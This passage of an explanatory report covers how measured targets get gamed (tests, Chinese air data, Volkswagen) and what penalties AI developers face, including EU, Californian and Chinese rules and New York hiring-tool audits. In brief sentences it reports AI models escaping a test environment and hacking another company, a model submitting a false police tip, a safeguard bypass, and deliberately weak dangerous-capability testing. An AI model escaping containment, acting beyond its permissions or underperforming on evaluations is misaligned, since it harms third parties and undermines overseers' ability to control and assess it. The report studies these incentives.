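Penalties also produced some improvement that showed up in NAEP scores. Issues in Science and Technology's *Do High-Stakes Tests Improve Learning?* describes a review of 14 studies of early state programmes and two of the 2002 federal law. The average effect on NAEP scores was about 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th to the 53rd percentile. Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, are more optimistic, partly because of newer research. They cite an estimate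 that the federal law raised elementary maths scores on NAEP by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

They still recommend checking gains on state tests against a lower-stakes test. Koretz finds that large gaps between state tests and NAEP are common but not universal, so a regulator cannot apply Kentucky's four-to-one ratio to every state.

### Air pollution in Chinese cities

China's central government judged city officials partly by the number of "blue-sky days", on which an air pollution index stood at 100 or below. The cities supplied the readings themselves. *Effortless Perfection* (Ghanem and Zhang, 2013) reports that air quality made up 20 points of a city's environmental grade from 2006 to 2010. A city got all 20 if at least 85% of days were blue-sky days and none if fewer than 30% were.

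Ghanem and Zhang applied McCrary's density test to daily readings from 113 cities between 2001 and 2010. About half the cities had a suspicious jump at the threshold for PM10 (airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across). They found no such evidence for sulphur dioxide or nitrogen dioxide, which seldom decided whether a day counted as blue.

The researchers would have preferred an independent measurement of the air. The US embassy in Beijing had published readings since 2008, but only for finer particles (PM2.5), which Chinese rules did not yet cover. The researchers instead paired similar cities and compared their pollution reports on days with similar visibility and weather. The irregularities were more likely on days when there was little wind to clear the air but visibility was good, so residents could not easily see that a low reading was false.

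RT Magazine's *Local Monitoring Stations Under-Report Air Pollution in China* describes a later comparison in five large cities, which found statistically significant differences between readings from local stations and those from monitors at US embassies and consulates. But air quality varies within a city, and an embassy monitor measures it at only one address, so a difference in levels could arise without any misreporting.

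#### Automatic stations and satellites

In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem by studying a change in how the same stations reported. Local officials used to collect the readings and submit them without outside checks, so they could leave out the worst hours or enter lower numbers. From 2012, China connected monitoring stations to a system that sent readings to the central government in real time. The penalty for dirty air remained, but officials lost much of their control over the data.

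The researchers compared readings from 654 stations in 123 cities just before and just after the switch to automated monitoring. Reported PM10 rose by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the average after automation. The American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022) gives a slightly lower figure from the published version of the study, 28.2 micrograms or roughly 30%.

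To check whether the air had really become dirtier at that moment, Greenstone and colleagues looked at satellite measurements of how much sunlight airborne particles block. These showed no change after adjustment for weather and season. The readings at US consulates did not jump significantly either. Satellites measure particles through the whole atmosphere, not exactly what people breathe at street level, but they should register a sudden increase this large.

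New equipment does not explain the jump, because the stations kept their old PM10 instruments and the new ones measured other pollutants. Officials might have timed the switch for a season when pollution was falling, to hide the jump. The jump was larger, at 57 micrograms, in the 84 cities that waited for the government's deadline. The new system required more hours of readings for each daily average, but the researchers found that this could not account for the increase.

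They also compared cities that switched on 1 January 2013 with cities that had not yet switched by the end of that year, matching each station in the first group with the nearest one in the second. Reported PM10 rose by roughly 24% to 32% relative to the matched stations. The difference lasted all year, so a brief disturbance during installation does not explain it.

The distortion varied widely between cities. Of 74 cities with enough data for separate estimates, 33 had a statistically significant increase, and in 12 the estimated increase exceeded 75 micrograms. Poorer cities and those with dirtier air tended to underreport more. The old figures therefore understated the country's pollution and made comparisons between cities misleading.

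Some tampering continued after automation. Caixin Global's *Northern China Chokes on Fake Emissions Data* (2017) reports the arrest of five environmental officials in Xi'an who had sabotaged air-quality detectors, partly by stuffing cotton yarn into the pipes. If others did the same soon after their stations switched to automated monitoring, the estimated jump understates the earlier distortion.

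### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Car makers cannot sell a model in the United States unless it meets emission limits in a laboratory test. The car stands on rollers while a driver follows a fixed sequence of speeds. In 2013 engineers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in three diesel cars and measured their exhaust on Californian roads. The research organisation that commissioned the work, the International Council on Clean Transportation, expected the results to show that diesel cars could be clean.

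The US limit for nitrogen oxides was 0.043 grams per kilometre. A Volkswagen Jetta and a Volkswagen Passat both met the limit in the laboratory, but on the road the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times.

A car may pollute more on the road without any deception because of hills, traffic and changing temperatures. The third car, a BMW, helped to test that explanation. On similar routes, it mostly stayed near or below the limit, exceeding it mainly on hilly rural roads. Ordinary driving conditions or a fault in the portable method would probably have affected all three cars. This is again a difference in differences, but it uses another car instead of an earlier year for comparison.

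Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update. The California Air Resources Board, the state's air-quality regulator, then tested updated cars on the road and in the laboratory. In one laboratory test, it repeatedly ran a single part of the official sequence, and emissions rose. Hills and weather could not explain the increase because the car was in the laboratory.

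The regulators refused to approve the 2016 models without an explanation, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its software detected the official test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, the software did this using signals such as steering position, speed and how long the engine had been running. It fully activated the emission controls only during the test, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit. Volkswagen had installed such software in about 11 million cars worldwide.

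### What a second measurement adds, and where none exists

Tests for bunching or unusual digits probably would not have caught Volkswagen, because the laboratory recorded the exhaust correctly and nobody needed to alter the figures. A second measurement can reveal this kind of gaming even when the distorted figures show no unusual pattern.

A second measurement can also show how large a distortion is. The density test identified Chinese cities with too many readings just below the threshold, but it could not show whether officials had also lowered readings far from the threshold. The jump in readings when monitoring was automated measured the total effect on the average.

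A second measurement is less useful for finding out who caused a distortion, or how. NAEP scores cannot be used to tell coaching from altered answer sheets, or to identify the schools responsible. The second measurement must also carry no penalty. If Kentucky had punished schools for poor NAEP results, teachers would have had the same reason to prepare pupils for NAEP as for the state test.

A second measurement is often little help in checking figures on rare events, because it may not record any. Suppose chemical plants conceal every serious leak, and the true rate is one serious leak a year for every 100 plants. An independent observer who watched 50 plants for a year would still have about a 60% chance of seeing none. Seeing none at 300 plants over a year would be barely enough to rule out a rate of one in 100 at the usual 95% level. A regulator can count small leaks instead, because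 they happen more often, but must then assume that a plant with few small leaks is also unlikely to have a serious one.

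## The penalties AI developers now face

Most rules that now apply to AI developers punish false or missing reports, whereas English hospitals and Chicago schools faced sanctions for poor figures.

Some rules do attach consequences to test results, but they push developers in opposite directions. China requires public chatbots to reach set scores on safety tests before launch, so a developer has a reason to make its model look safer than it is. Under American pre-release checks and developers' own safety policies, a high score on a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer systems, has consequences, so a developer has a reason to make its model look less capable than it is. Anyone who suspects that a score is distorted therefore needs to know which consequence the developer faced before guessing whether the score is too high or too low.

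| Rule | Trigger | Consequence | Does a test score trigger it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Broken duties, false or missing information, refused access to a model | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; in extreme cases, recall of the model | No |
| California's SB 53 | False statement, missing report, breach of the developer's own safety framework | Up to $1 million per violation | Only through thresholds that the developer sets |
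| US consumer protection law | Accuracy claim without good evidence | Order or settlement restricting future claims | No, only an unsupported claim about a score |
| US incident requirement, October 2026 | Failure to notify those affected or to deal with the incident | None announced | No |
| China's generative AI standard | Pass or refusal rates outside set limits | No registration, so no public launch | Yes, a poor one |
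| US export controls, June 2026 | Reported way around a model's safeguards | Withdrawal of two models | No |
| US pre-release testing | Advanced hacking ability | Government access before release, sometimes a slower launch | Yes, a high one |
| Developers' own safety policies | Dangerous ability above a threshold | Extra safeguards or delay | Yes, a high one |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, entered into force in 2024, but its obligations take effect in stages. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and AI agents. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* reports that the office can request technical documentation, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and issue fines.

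*Article 101* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine a developer that breaks the Act's rules, ignores a request for information or answers it with "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information", fails to take a measure the Commission has requested, or refuses access to a model the Commission wants to evaluate. The developer must have acted intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum for any company with a turnover above €500 million.

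None of the four grounds is a test score, and truthfully reporting a bad result does not break the law. But developers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, and according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), inadequate safeguards can lead to the same maximum fine. A bad result could therefore become evidence against the developer that reported it. This outcome penalty has no pass mark, so there is no fixed value at which reported results would bunch.

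Refusing to let the Commission test a model can be penalised as heavily as lying about it. A developer with something to hide would prefer to avoid the Commission's test, because it provides a second measurement. Mondaq explains that the AI Office can evaluate a model itself when the information it has received is insufficient. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). But its evaluation unit has only 36 people, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

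The Commission first used these powers in late August 2026, when it sent developers formal requests for information. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported them on 26 August, so at least some had gone out by then. Mondaq counts more than 30 companies for the questions on copyright and training data alone, but Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible, told reporters that about 20 companies received questions on copyright and about ten received questions on safety, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Virkkunen named the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients, along with Chinese companies. The Commission also sent guidance on how outsiders should evaluate the models.

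Such requests are a preliminary step that may lead to a formal investigation, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). No fine under Article 101 has become public.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a law on the most advanced AI models, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", which have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as "large" and have more duties. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. With each new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, though the law does not require it to use any.

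A large developer can owe up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, fails to report a serious incident, or doesn't follow its own framework. Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty. Legislators reduced the maximum from $10 million and added an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, according to a State Assembly analysis.

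The law bars every frontier developer from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but its civil penalties apply only to large developers. A start-up with revenue of $400 million would break the law by publishing a false risk assessment, but would owe no civil penalty under that law.

The simple model of misreporting shows how much the size of the penalty matters. Suppose a developer has an annual turnover of 20 billion dollars or euros, and an honest report would delay a launch and cost it 100 million. The maximum EU fine is 600 million, so a one-in-six chance of detection is enough to make lying unprofitable. The civil penalty for a single violation of SB 53 is less than the cost of the delay, so on that penalty alone, lying would be profitable even if the attorney general were certain to find out. In practice, one false report might contain several violations, and exposure would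 also damage the developer's reputation and could bring other lawsuits.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and therefore SB 53, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model "High" for its hacking ability, and the dispute was over which safeguards that rating required. According to Fortune (2026), the group argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said the law sets a low floor, because a developer need only "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", communicate honestly about it and not violate it.

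No penalty under SB 53 has become public, but California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment in July and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports claims of public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices, and mentions no claim under SB 53. The state argues that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. If the suit succeeds, it will penalize careless testing. Developers could respond by building safer test environments or by testing dangerous abilities less, but less testing would leave regulators with less information.

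### Incident reports

SB 53 also requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Because of how the law defines these incidents, California could record few of them despite many serious failures. Theft of a model or loss of control over one counts only if someone is killed or injured as a result. A model that deceives its own developer to get around monitoring can count without any injury, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it. The attack on Hugging Face may therefore have fallen outside the definition.

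In October 2026, the federal government added a broader requirement that AI companies notify affected parties and address security incidents involving their models. Officials announced it shortly after Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on outside systems. One model had submitted a false homicide tip to the police, and AI agents had sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department. NDTV Profit's report on the announcement mentions no penalty for failing to comply.

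### Advertised accuracy

American authorities have also acted against companies that advertised higher accuracy than their evidence supported. In April 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, announced a case against Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing on general-purpose content found an accuracy of 53%, little better than tossing a coin. The FTC alleged that the model had been trained or tuned to classify only academic writing.

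The 45-point gap may come partly from the choice of test material, since an accuracy figure can be roughly right for student essays and badly wrong for the blog posts and marketing texts that customers want to check. The settlement barred Workado from making accuracy claims without reliable evidence and required it to keep that evidence, but did not fine the company.

The attorney general of Texas had reached a similar settlement in September 2024 with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' records for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" (hallucinations are invented statements) of less than 0.001%, or one in 100,000. After an investigation, the attorney general found that this figure was probably inaccurate but did not publish a corrected one. Pieces denied breaking the law and paid no fine. It agreed to explain how it defines and calculates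 any such figure it advertises.

To support the claim of a severe error rate below one in 100,000 at the usual 95% confidence level, a tester would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. A regulator can ask how many cases were checked before running any tests, and can doubt the claim without knowing the true rate.

In both cases, the offence was what the developer claimed about its product. Workado could lawfully have sold a detector that it described as 53% accurate, though few people would have bought it. New York City's hiring law, discussed in the next section, similarly penalises employers for lacking a bias audit, not for a poor result.

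### China's pass marks

China's rules most closely resemble the penalties that English hospitals faced, because developers there have to meet a numerical target. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI services to the Chinese public have had to carry out a security assessment and register with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, if those services could influence public opinion. The national standard for these assessments, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. It is formally a recommendation, but regulators use it when deciding whether a service may launch.

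The service builds its own bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, which range from subversion of the state to discrimination and breaches of privacy. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer and at least 500 that it should not refuse. It then draws random samples and compares the results with three limits:

| Test | Minimum sample | Limit |
|---|---|---|
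| Acceptable answers to questions covering the 31 risks | 1,000 | At least 90% |
| Refusals of questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% |
| Refusals of questions the model should answer | 300 | At most 5% |

The last limit prevents developers from meeting the 95% requirement the easiest way, with a model that refuses anything sensitive. Some family doctors in England met their 48-hour target in a similar way, by refusing to take bookings more than 48 hours ahead. A service can still satisfy both limits by learning to distinguish the kinds of question in the bank, even if it handles other questions badly.

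Services that fall just short of a limit can also pass by chance. Suppose a model refuses 94% of the questions it should refuse. In a sample of 300 such questions, it would answer 18 on average, and the limit allows 15, so it should fail. It would still pass a little more than a quarter of the time. A developer could raise that chance to about 60%, without falsifying any results, by drawing three samples and submitting the best.

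The developer has a clear incentive to inflate its results, and it controls more of the measurement than an English hospital did, because it writes the questions, draws the sample and judges most of the answers. The regulator can test a service itself before approving it, which limits how far a developer can inflate the result. But services do not publish these self-assessments, so outsiders cannot check whether results bunch at 90% or 95%, and the amount of inflation is unknown.

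### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order under which developers would voluntarily give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order rules out a mandatory licence. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to suspend foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

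According to Anthropic, whose account the law firm Greenberg Traurig summarises, the government issued the order because it was worried about a possible way of bypassing the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities. No published score triggered the order. The Coffman Chronicle's *Trump Administration Lifts Anthropic AI Restrictions After New Security Safeguard*, citing *WIRED*, traces the concern to a report from Amazon. Anthropic called the problem narrow and complained that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Most public information about the trigger therefore comes from Anthropic, the company the order affected.

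The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. It had trained a new classifier, a program that detects and blocks dangerous requests, and reported that the classifier stopped the behaviour described in the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases. That figure may well be correct, but it covers one known bypass that the classifier was trained to block. Like the Texarkana pupils' scores on questions they had been taught, it is weak evidence about other cases.

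Anthropic also promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on the release of future models, and report malicious activity, according to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* adds that the company will share information on bypasses and give the government access to models before release.

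The withdrawal was a penalty for a safeguard that someone had reportedly bypassed. It gives developers a strong reason to make their safeguards work, but also a reason not to search too hard for bypasses or report those they find, since an unreported bypass has no legal consequences. The warning apparently came from another company, which makes staying silent riskier.

### High scores on dangerous abilities

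Two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI slowed its next release at the government's request, launching GPT-5.6 on 26 June to only a small group of partners. It received approval for a broad launch in early July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing, regardless of the executive order's wording. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but nobody disputes the sequence of events.

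According to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*, several agencies are to develop classified benchmarks on which a high score would identify a model as having advanced hacking abilities. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the order was meant for models that represent a "meaningful step-change" in such abilities, not for incremental new versions. A developer that wants to avoid a review therefore has a reason to present a new model as a small improvement.

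The government has not published the framework that implements the order, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists the models it covers among the matters still unclear. Keeping the test questions secret makes it harder to prepare a model for them, but if the threshold for review is also secret, developers cannot tell what the government expects and outsiders cannot check whether it treats companies alike. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes keeping the detailed tests classified while publishing a simple measure of computing power or ability that determines which models the government reviews. Export rules for computer hardware already work this way.

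Developers' own policies contain similar thresholds. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before release for a model with "High" ability in areas such as hacking or biology. For a "Critical" model, it also requires safeguards during development. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for helping people make weapons of mass destruction. A policy that requires safeguards even when results are inconclusive gives the developer less to gain from a weak test.

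Under a policy that requires safeguards only after a clear positive result, a developer benefits from testing badly. The score depends on *elicitation*, an evaluator's effort to draw out a model's best performance. A developer could give the model too little time or too few tools, then accurately report the low score. The EU and Californian penalties for false reports would be hard to apply because the reported score would be true, although a report that hid the test's weakness might still count as misleading.

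SB 53 makes it illegal for large developers to break these policies, but lets them set the thresholds. A developer that expects its next model to cross a threshold can raise the threshold, as long as it publishes the revised policy with a justification within 30 days and follows it. The government set the four-hour limit for English hospitals, but an AI developer facing a penalty sets its own limit as well as running the test.

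The laws mostly apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, so developers usually cannot avoid them by having a model do badly on a test. California's limit is 10²⁶ operations. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", which brings heavier duties for its developer. The European Commission can also put a model trained with less computation in that category because of its abilities, including its benchmark results, so a high score can still lead to those duties for a model near the limit.

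Developers sometimes have reasons to publicize dangerous capabilities. Customers pay for capable models, and skill at finding security flaws is valuable to people who defend computer systems. Anthropic itself announced Mythos's hacking abilities in April 2026, and the Center for American Progress traces the June executive order to that announcement. Virkkunen has suggested that some of the industry's warnings about the dangers of AI could be marketing, but added that a company should not put a system on the market if it considers it very dangerous. The same hacking score can attract customers and delay a launch, and which effect matters more to a developer may vary by model.

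## Bias audits of hiring software in New York City

Many employers use software to score job applicants or to decide who reaches the next stage. New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, bars employers from using some of these tools unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. The auditor must be independent, and the employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the tool. The department began enforcing the law in July 2023.

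Like most rules for AI developers, the city's audit law does not punish a poor result, but that result can still cause an employer trouble under discrimination law. The published audits are therefore an unusual chance to study a whole group of AI scores that carry legal risk.

### The impact ratio

The auditor has to compare men with women, racial and ethnic groups with one another, and combinations such as Hispanic women with Asian men. If the tool selects applicants, the auditor calculates the share of each group that it selects, and then

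impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most-selected group.

Suppose a tool selects 120 of 200 men (60%) and 45 of 100 women (45%). The ratio for women is 45/60, or 0.75. If the tool only gives scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

Federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice harms a group. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and a ratio above or below 0.8 does not establish whether an employer has discriminated. Under Local Law 144, the employer in the example could publish its ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool without penalty. It would owe the city $500 to $1,500 a day only if it failed to complete the audit or give the required notice.

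A rejected applicant or a regulator could use the published figure in a discrimination case. Who is likely to do so has changed since the city's law took effect. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based only on a practice's unequal effects. In December 2025 New York State amended its Human Rights Law to expressly allow such claims (National Law Review, *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*).

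### The 2023 search for audits

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators at Cornell University searched for audits and notices from 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each employer. Most of the employers had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. The students found 18 audit reports (5% of employers) and 13 notices (3%), and 11 employers had published both.

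Some employers had posted the same report as their software vendor, which left 13 different reports. Nine of the 386 impact ratios in these reports, about 2%, were below 0.8, although the study elsewhere gives the share above 0.8 as 96%.

Some employers in that 95% may have complied with the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether they do any of these things. A company that gives a tool's score more weight than any other factor needs an audit, while another company using the same software may not.

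An employer without a published audit may therefore use no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have commissioned an audit and hidden the result. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot identify those that do not. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. One employer published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered.

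### What selective publication could do

Suppose 100 employers each have a hiring system audited, and 60 of the audits are passes, meaning that every ratio in the audit is at least 0.8. If 30% of the employers with a pass publish their audit, and 2.5% of the others do, the public sees 18 passes and one failure. The pass rate is then about 95% among published audits but 60% among all audits, even though nobody has altered any numbers.

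More generally,

published passes per failure = true passes per failure × *r*,

where *r* is how many times likelier a passing audit is to be published. In the example, 60/40 is 1.5, *r* is 12, and the result is 18.

There is some direct evidence that employers publish audits selectively. In interviews for a companion study, people who work in the audit industry said that many, if not most, tools on the market fall short of the four-fifths rule. Several audit firms had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also know of an employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have done so either to hide a bad result or because it had stopped using the tool. Some employers therefore probably withhold audits, but interviews with people who sell audits cannot show how many.

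The penalties give employers a financial reason to withhold a poor audit. A violation that lasts all year can cost an employer at most $547,500, while a discrimination case can cost much more. If the chance of paying that maximum is 1%, the expected penalty for hiding an audit is $5,475.

### A larger collection of audits

The published results look less favourable in a later study, *Auditing the Audits* (2025). Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent more than a year collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024, and found 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8.

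The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because one counts ratios and the other counts audits. The 13 earlier reports averaged about 30 ratios each, so their nine low ratios could have come from one report or from as many as nine. Almost all of the published ratios can be above 0.8 even when half of the audits contain one that is not.

This matters for the argument about selective publication. The table applies the formula to both pass rates.

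| Times likelier that a passing audit is published (*r*) | True pass rate if 95% of published audits pass | True pass rate if 47% of published audits pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 95% | 47% |
| 3 | 86% | 23% |
| 12 | 60% | 7% |

If selection were as strong as in the example, the larger collection would imply that only 7% of all audits pass. That seems too low, though less so if a pass is defined strictly, because even a perfectly fair tool can then fail by chance. Suppose a tool gives every applicant a 50% chance of selection, whatever their group, and ten of the groups in the audit have 50 applicants each. For each of these groups, there is a 6% chance that the tool selects fewer than 20 people, which puts the group's ratio below 0.8 even if the most-selected group's rate is exactly 50%. The chance that this happens to at least one of the ten groups is about 46%.

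A low ratio for a small group is therefore weak evidence of bias, and employers may worry less about publishing one than about publishing a low ratio for all women. All the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone. The larger collection makes very strong selection unlikely but is compatible with milder selection.

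The law requires a new audit every year, but the researchers found 2024 versions of only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. If the other 12 had lower ratios than the 13 that employers renewed, that would point to selective publication. The researchers have released their dataset, so others can check.

### Other ways to get a high ratio

High published ratios could also mean that the tools are fair, or that companies fixed or dropped the biased ones before an audit, as the law's supporters hoped. Vendors know that 0.8 matters and can adjust a tool until its ratio reaches that level. If they stopped adjusting at that point, ratios should cluster just above 0.8, which withheld audits alone would not cause.

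The choice of data can also raise a ratio. Auditors may use invented "test data" when an employer has too few real applicants, and 16% of the reports relied on it. Gerchick and colleagues found that in some of these audits, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. Random scores give every group about the same result, regardless of how the tool would have scored real people. Auditors may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can publish a report with few or none of its own applicants. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that employers may leave out data from particular periods if they disclose the omission.

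Missing information is a bigger problem, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, and another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, the rate for women would be 45 out of 150, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.6. On this worst-case assumption, 70% of the ratios the researchers could check could be below 0.8. If the missing applicants instead belonged to each group in the same proportions as the others, the figure would be 28%.

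In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest selection rate. This usually happened because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. The disagreement may be innocent, but the choice of comparison can decide whether a group reaches 0.8. For example, if three groups have selection rates of 50%, 45% and 38%, the third has a ratio of 0.76 against the first and 0.84 against the second.

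The rule for scoring tools can hide bias even when the auditor follows it exactly. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), who work for the audit firm Holistic AI, object in *Local Law 144* that the rule only considers whether each person scores above the median. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but the top 20 applicants are 15 men and 5 women. The audit's ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, the ratio for interviews is 0.33.

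Grouping different jobs together has a similar effect, as researchers found at a public employment agency in Barcelona. Women made up 51.5% of the people registered there and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that is not statistically significant. But *Applied and Filtered* (2026) reports ratios between the sexes of 0.786 in shortlisting for jobs with mid-range salaries and 0.758 for full-time jobs. New York's rules would have required the auditor to look at race as well, but not to examine different kinds of job separately.

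### Enforcement

The city has mostly waited for complaints. In June 2025, Vilda Vera Mayuga, then the department's commissioner, told the City Council that the department had received few complaints and was not an expert in AI or discrimination (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025).

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of this work that called the enforcement ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's telephone line and that 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. The small number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers were obeying the law.

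The department had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 possible violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Both work for DCI, a consulting firm that conducts many of these audits. One company could have several possible violations, so the figure of 17 does not mean that half of the companies broke the law.

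The 32 companies came from lists of employers already known to have published an audit, so neither the department nor the Comptroller could have found a withheld audit by checking them. The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, including better reviews of the audits. But it declined to investigate all 17 possible violations, or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has complained about.

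Enforcement may become stricter. Under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, the department has set up a research division with 36 data scientists, technologists and economists, and the mayor plans to add 71 posts to its staff of 450. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) describes a policy statement from this autumn that warns companies about algorithms that harm workers, and gives Local Law 144 as an example of a law the department enforces. The department's largest settlement of the year, $131.5 million from DoorDash, was about delivery workers' pay.

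If the city begins to punish missing audits, the published results should get worse at first, even if the tools stay the same. In the example with 100 employers, suppose the threat of fines led employers with failing audits to publish 30% of the time, as often as the rest. The published pass rate would fall from 95% to 60%, and a reader who took the figures at face value would think that hiring software had become more biased. Employers could also keep their audits unpublished by giving the software slightly less weight and declaring that the law no longer covers them.

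## How reported scores of AI models can be distorted and checked

AI developers publish most of their test scores to attract customers, whereas New York's employers publish bias audits because a law requires it. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and a high place on a popular one brings press coverage and sales. Nearly all the evidence on distorted AI scores comes from this commercial competition, so it shows which distortions are possible but not how a developer behaves when a regulator threatens to fine it. Because developers compete for high scores, researchers also know more about scores that are too high than about scores that are too low.

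### The best of several variants

Towards the end of development, a company usually has several variants of a new model, which differ in their final tuning. Suppose ten variants are equally good, and chance spreads their scores around the average with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the developer tests all ten and publishes only the best score, that score will typically be about 3 points too high. The inflation grows with the number of variants, but ever more slowly:

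| Variants tested | Expected lead of the best over the average, in standard deviations | With a spread of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 4.0 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.5 |

If a developer tests several variants of a model and reports only the best score, an auditor who checked the log of that variant's test would find nothing wrong, because the variant did earn its score. A Chinese developer that draws three samples of questions and submits the best result gains in the same way.

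If the variants really differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real:

real share of the lead = variance from real differences / total variance.

When real differences and chance contribute equally to the variation in scores, the highest-scoring of ten variants scores 3 points above the average variant but is only 1.5 points better. Users get that 1.5-point improvement if the developer releases this variant. Retesting it alone on different questions should remove the other 1.5 points, which are due to chance.

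### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

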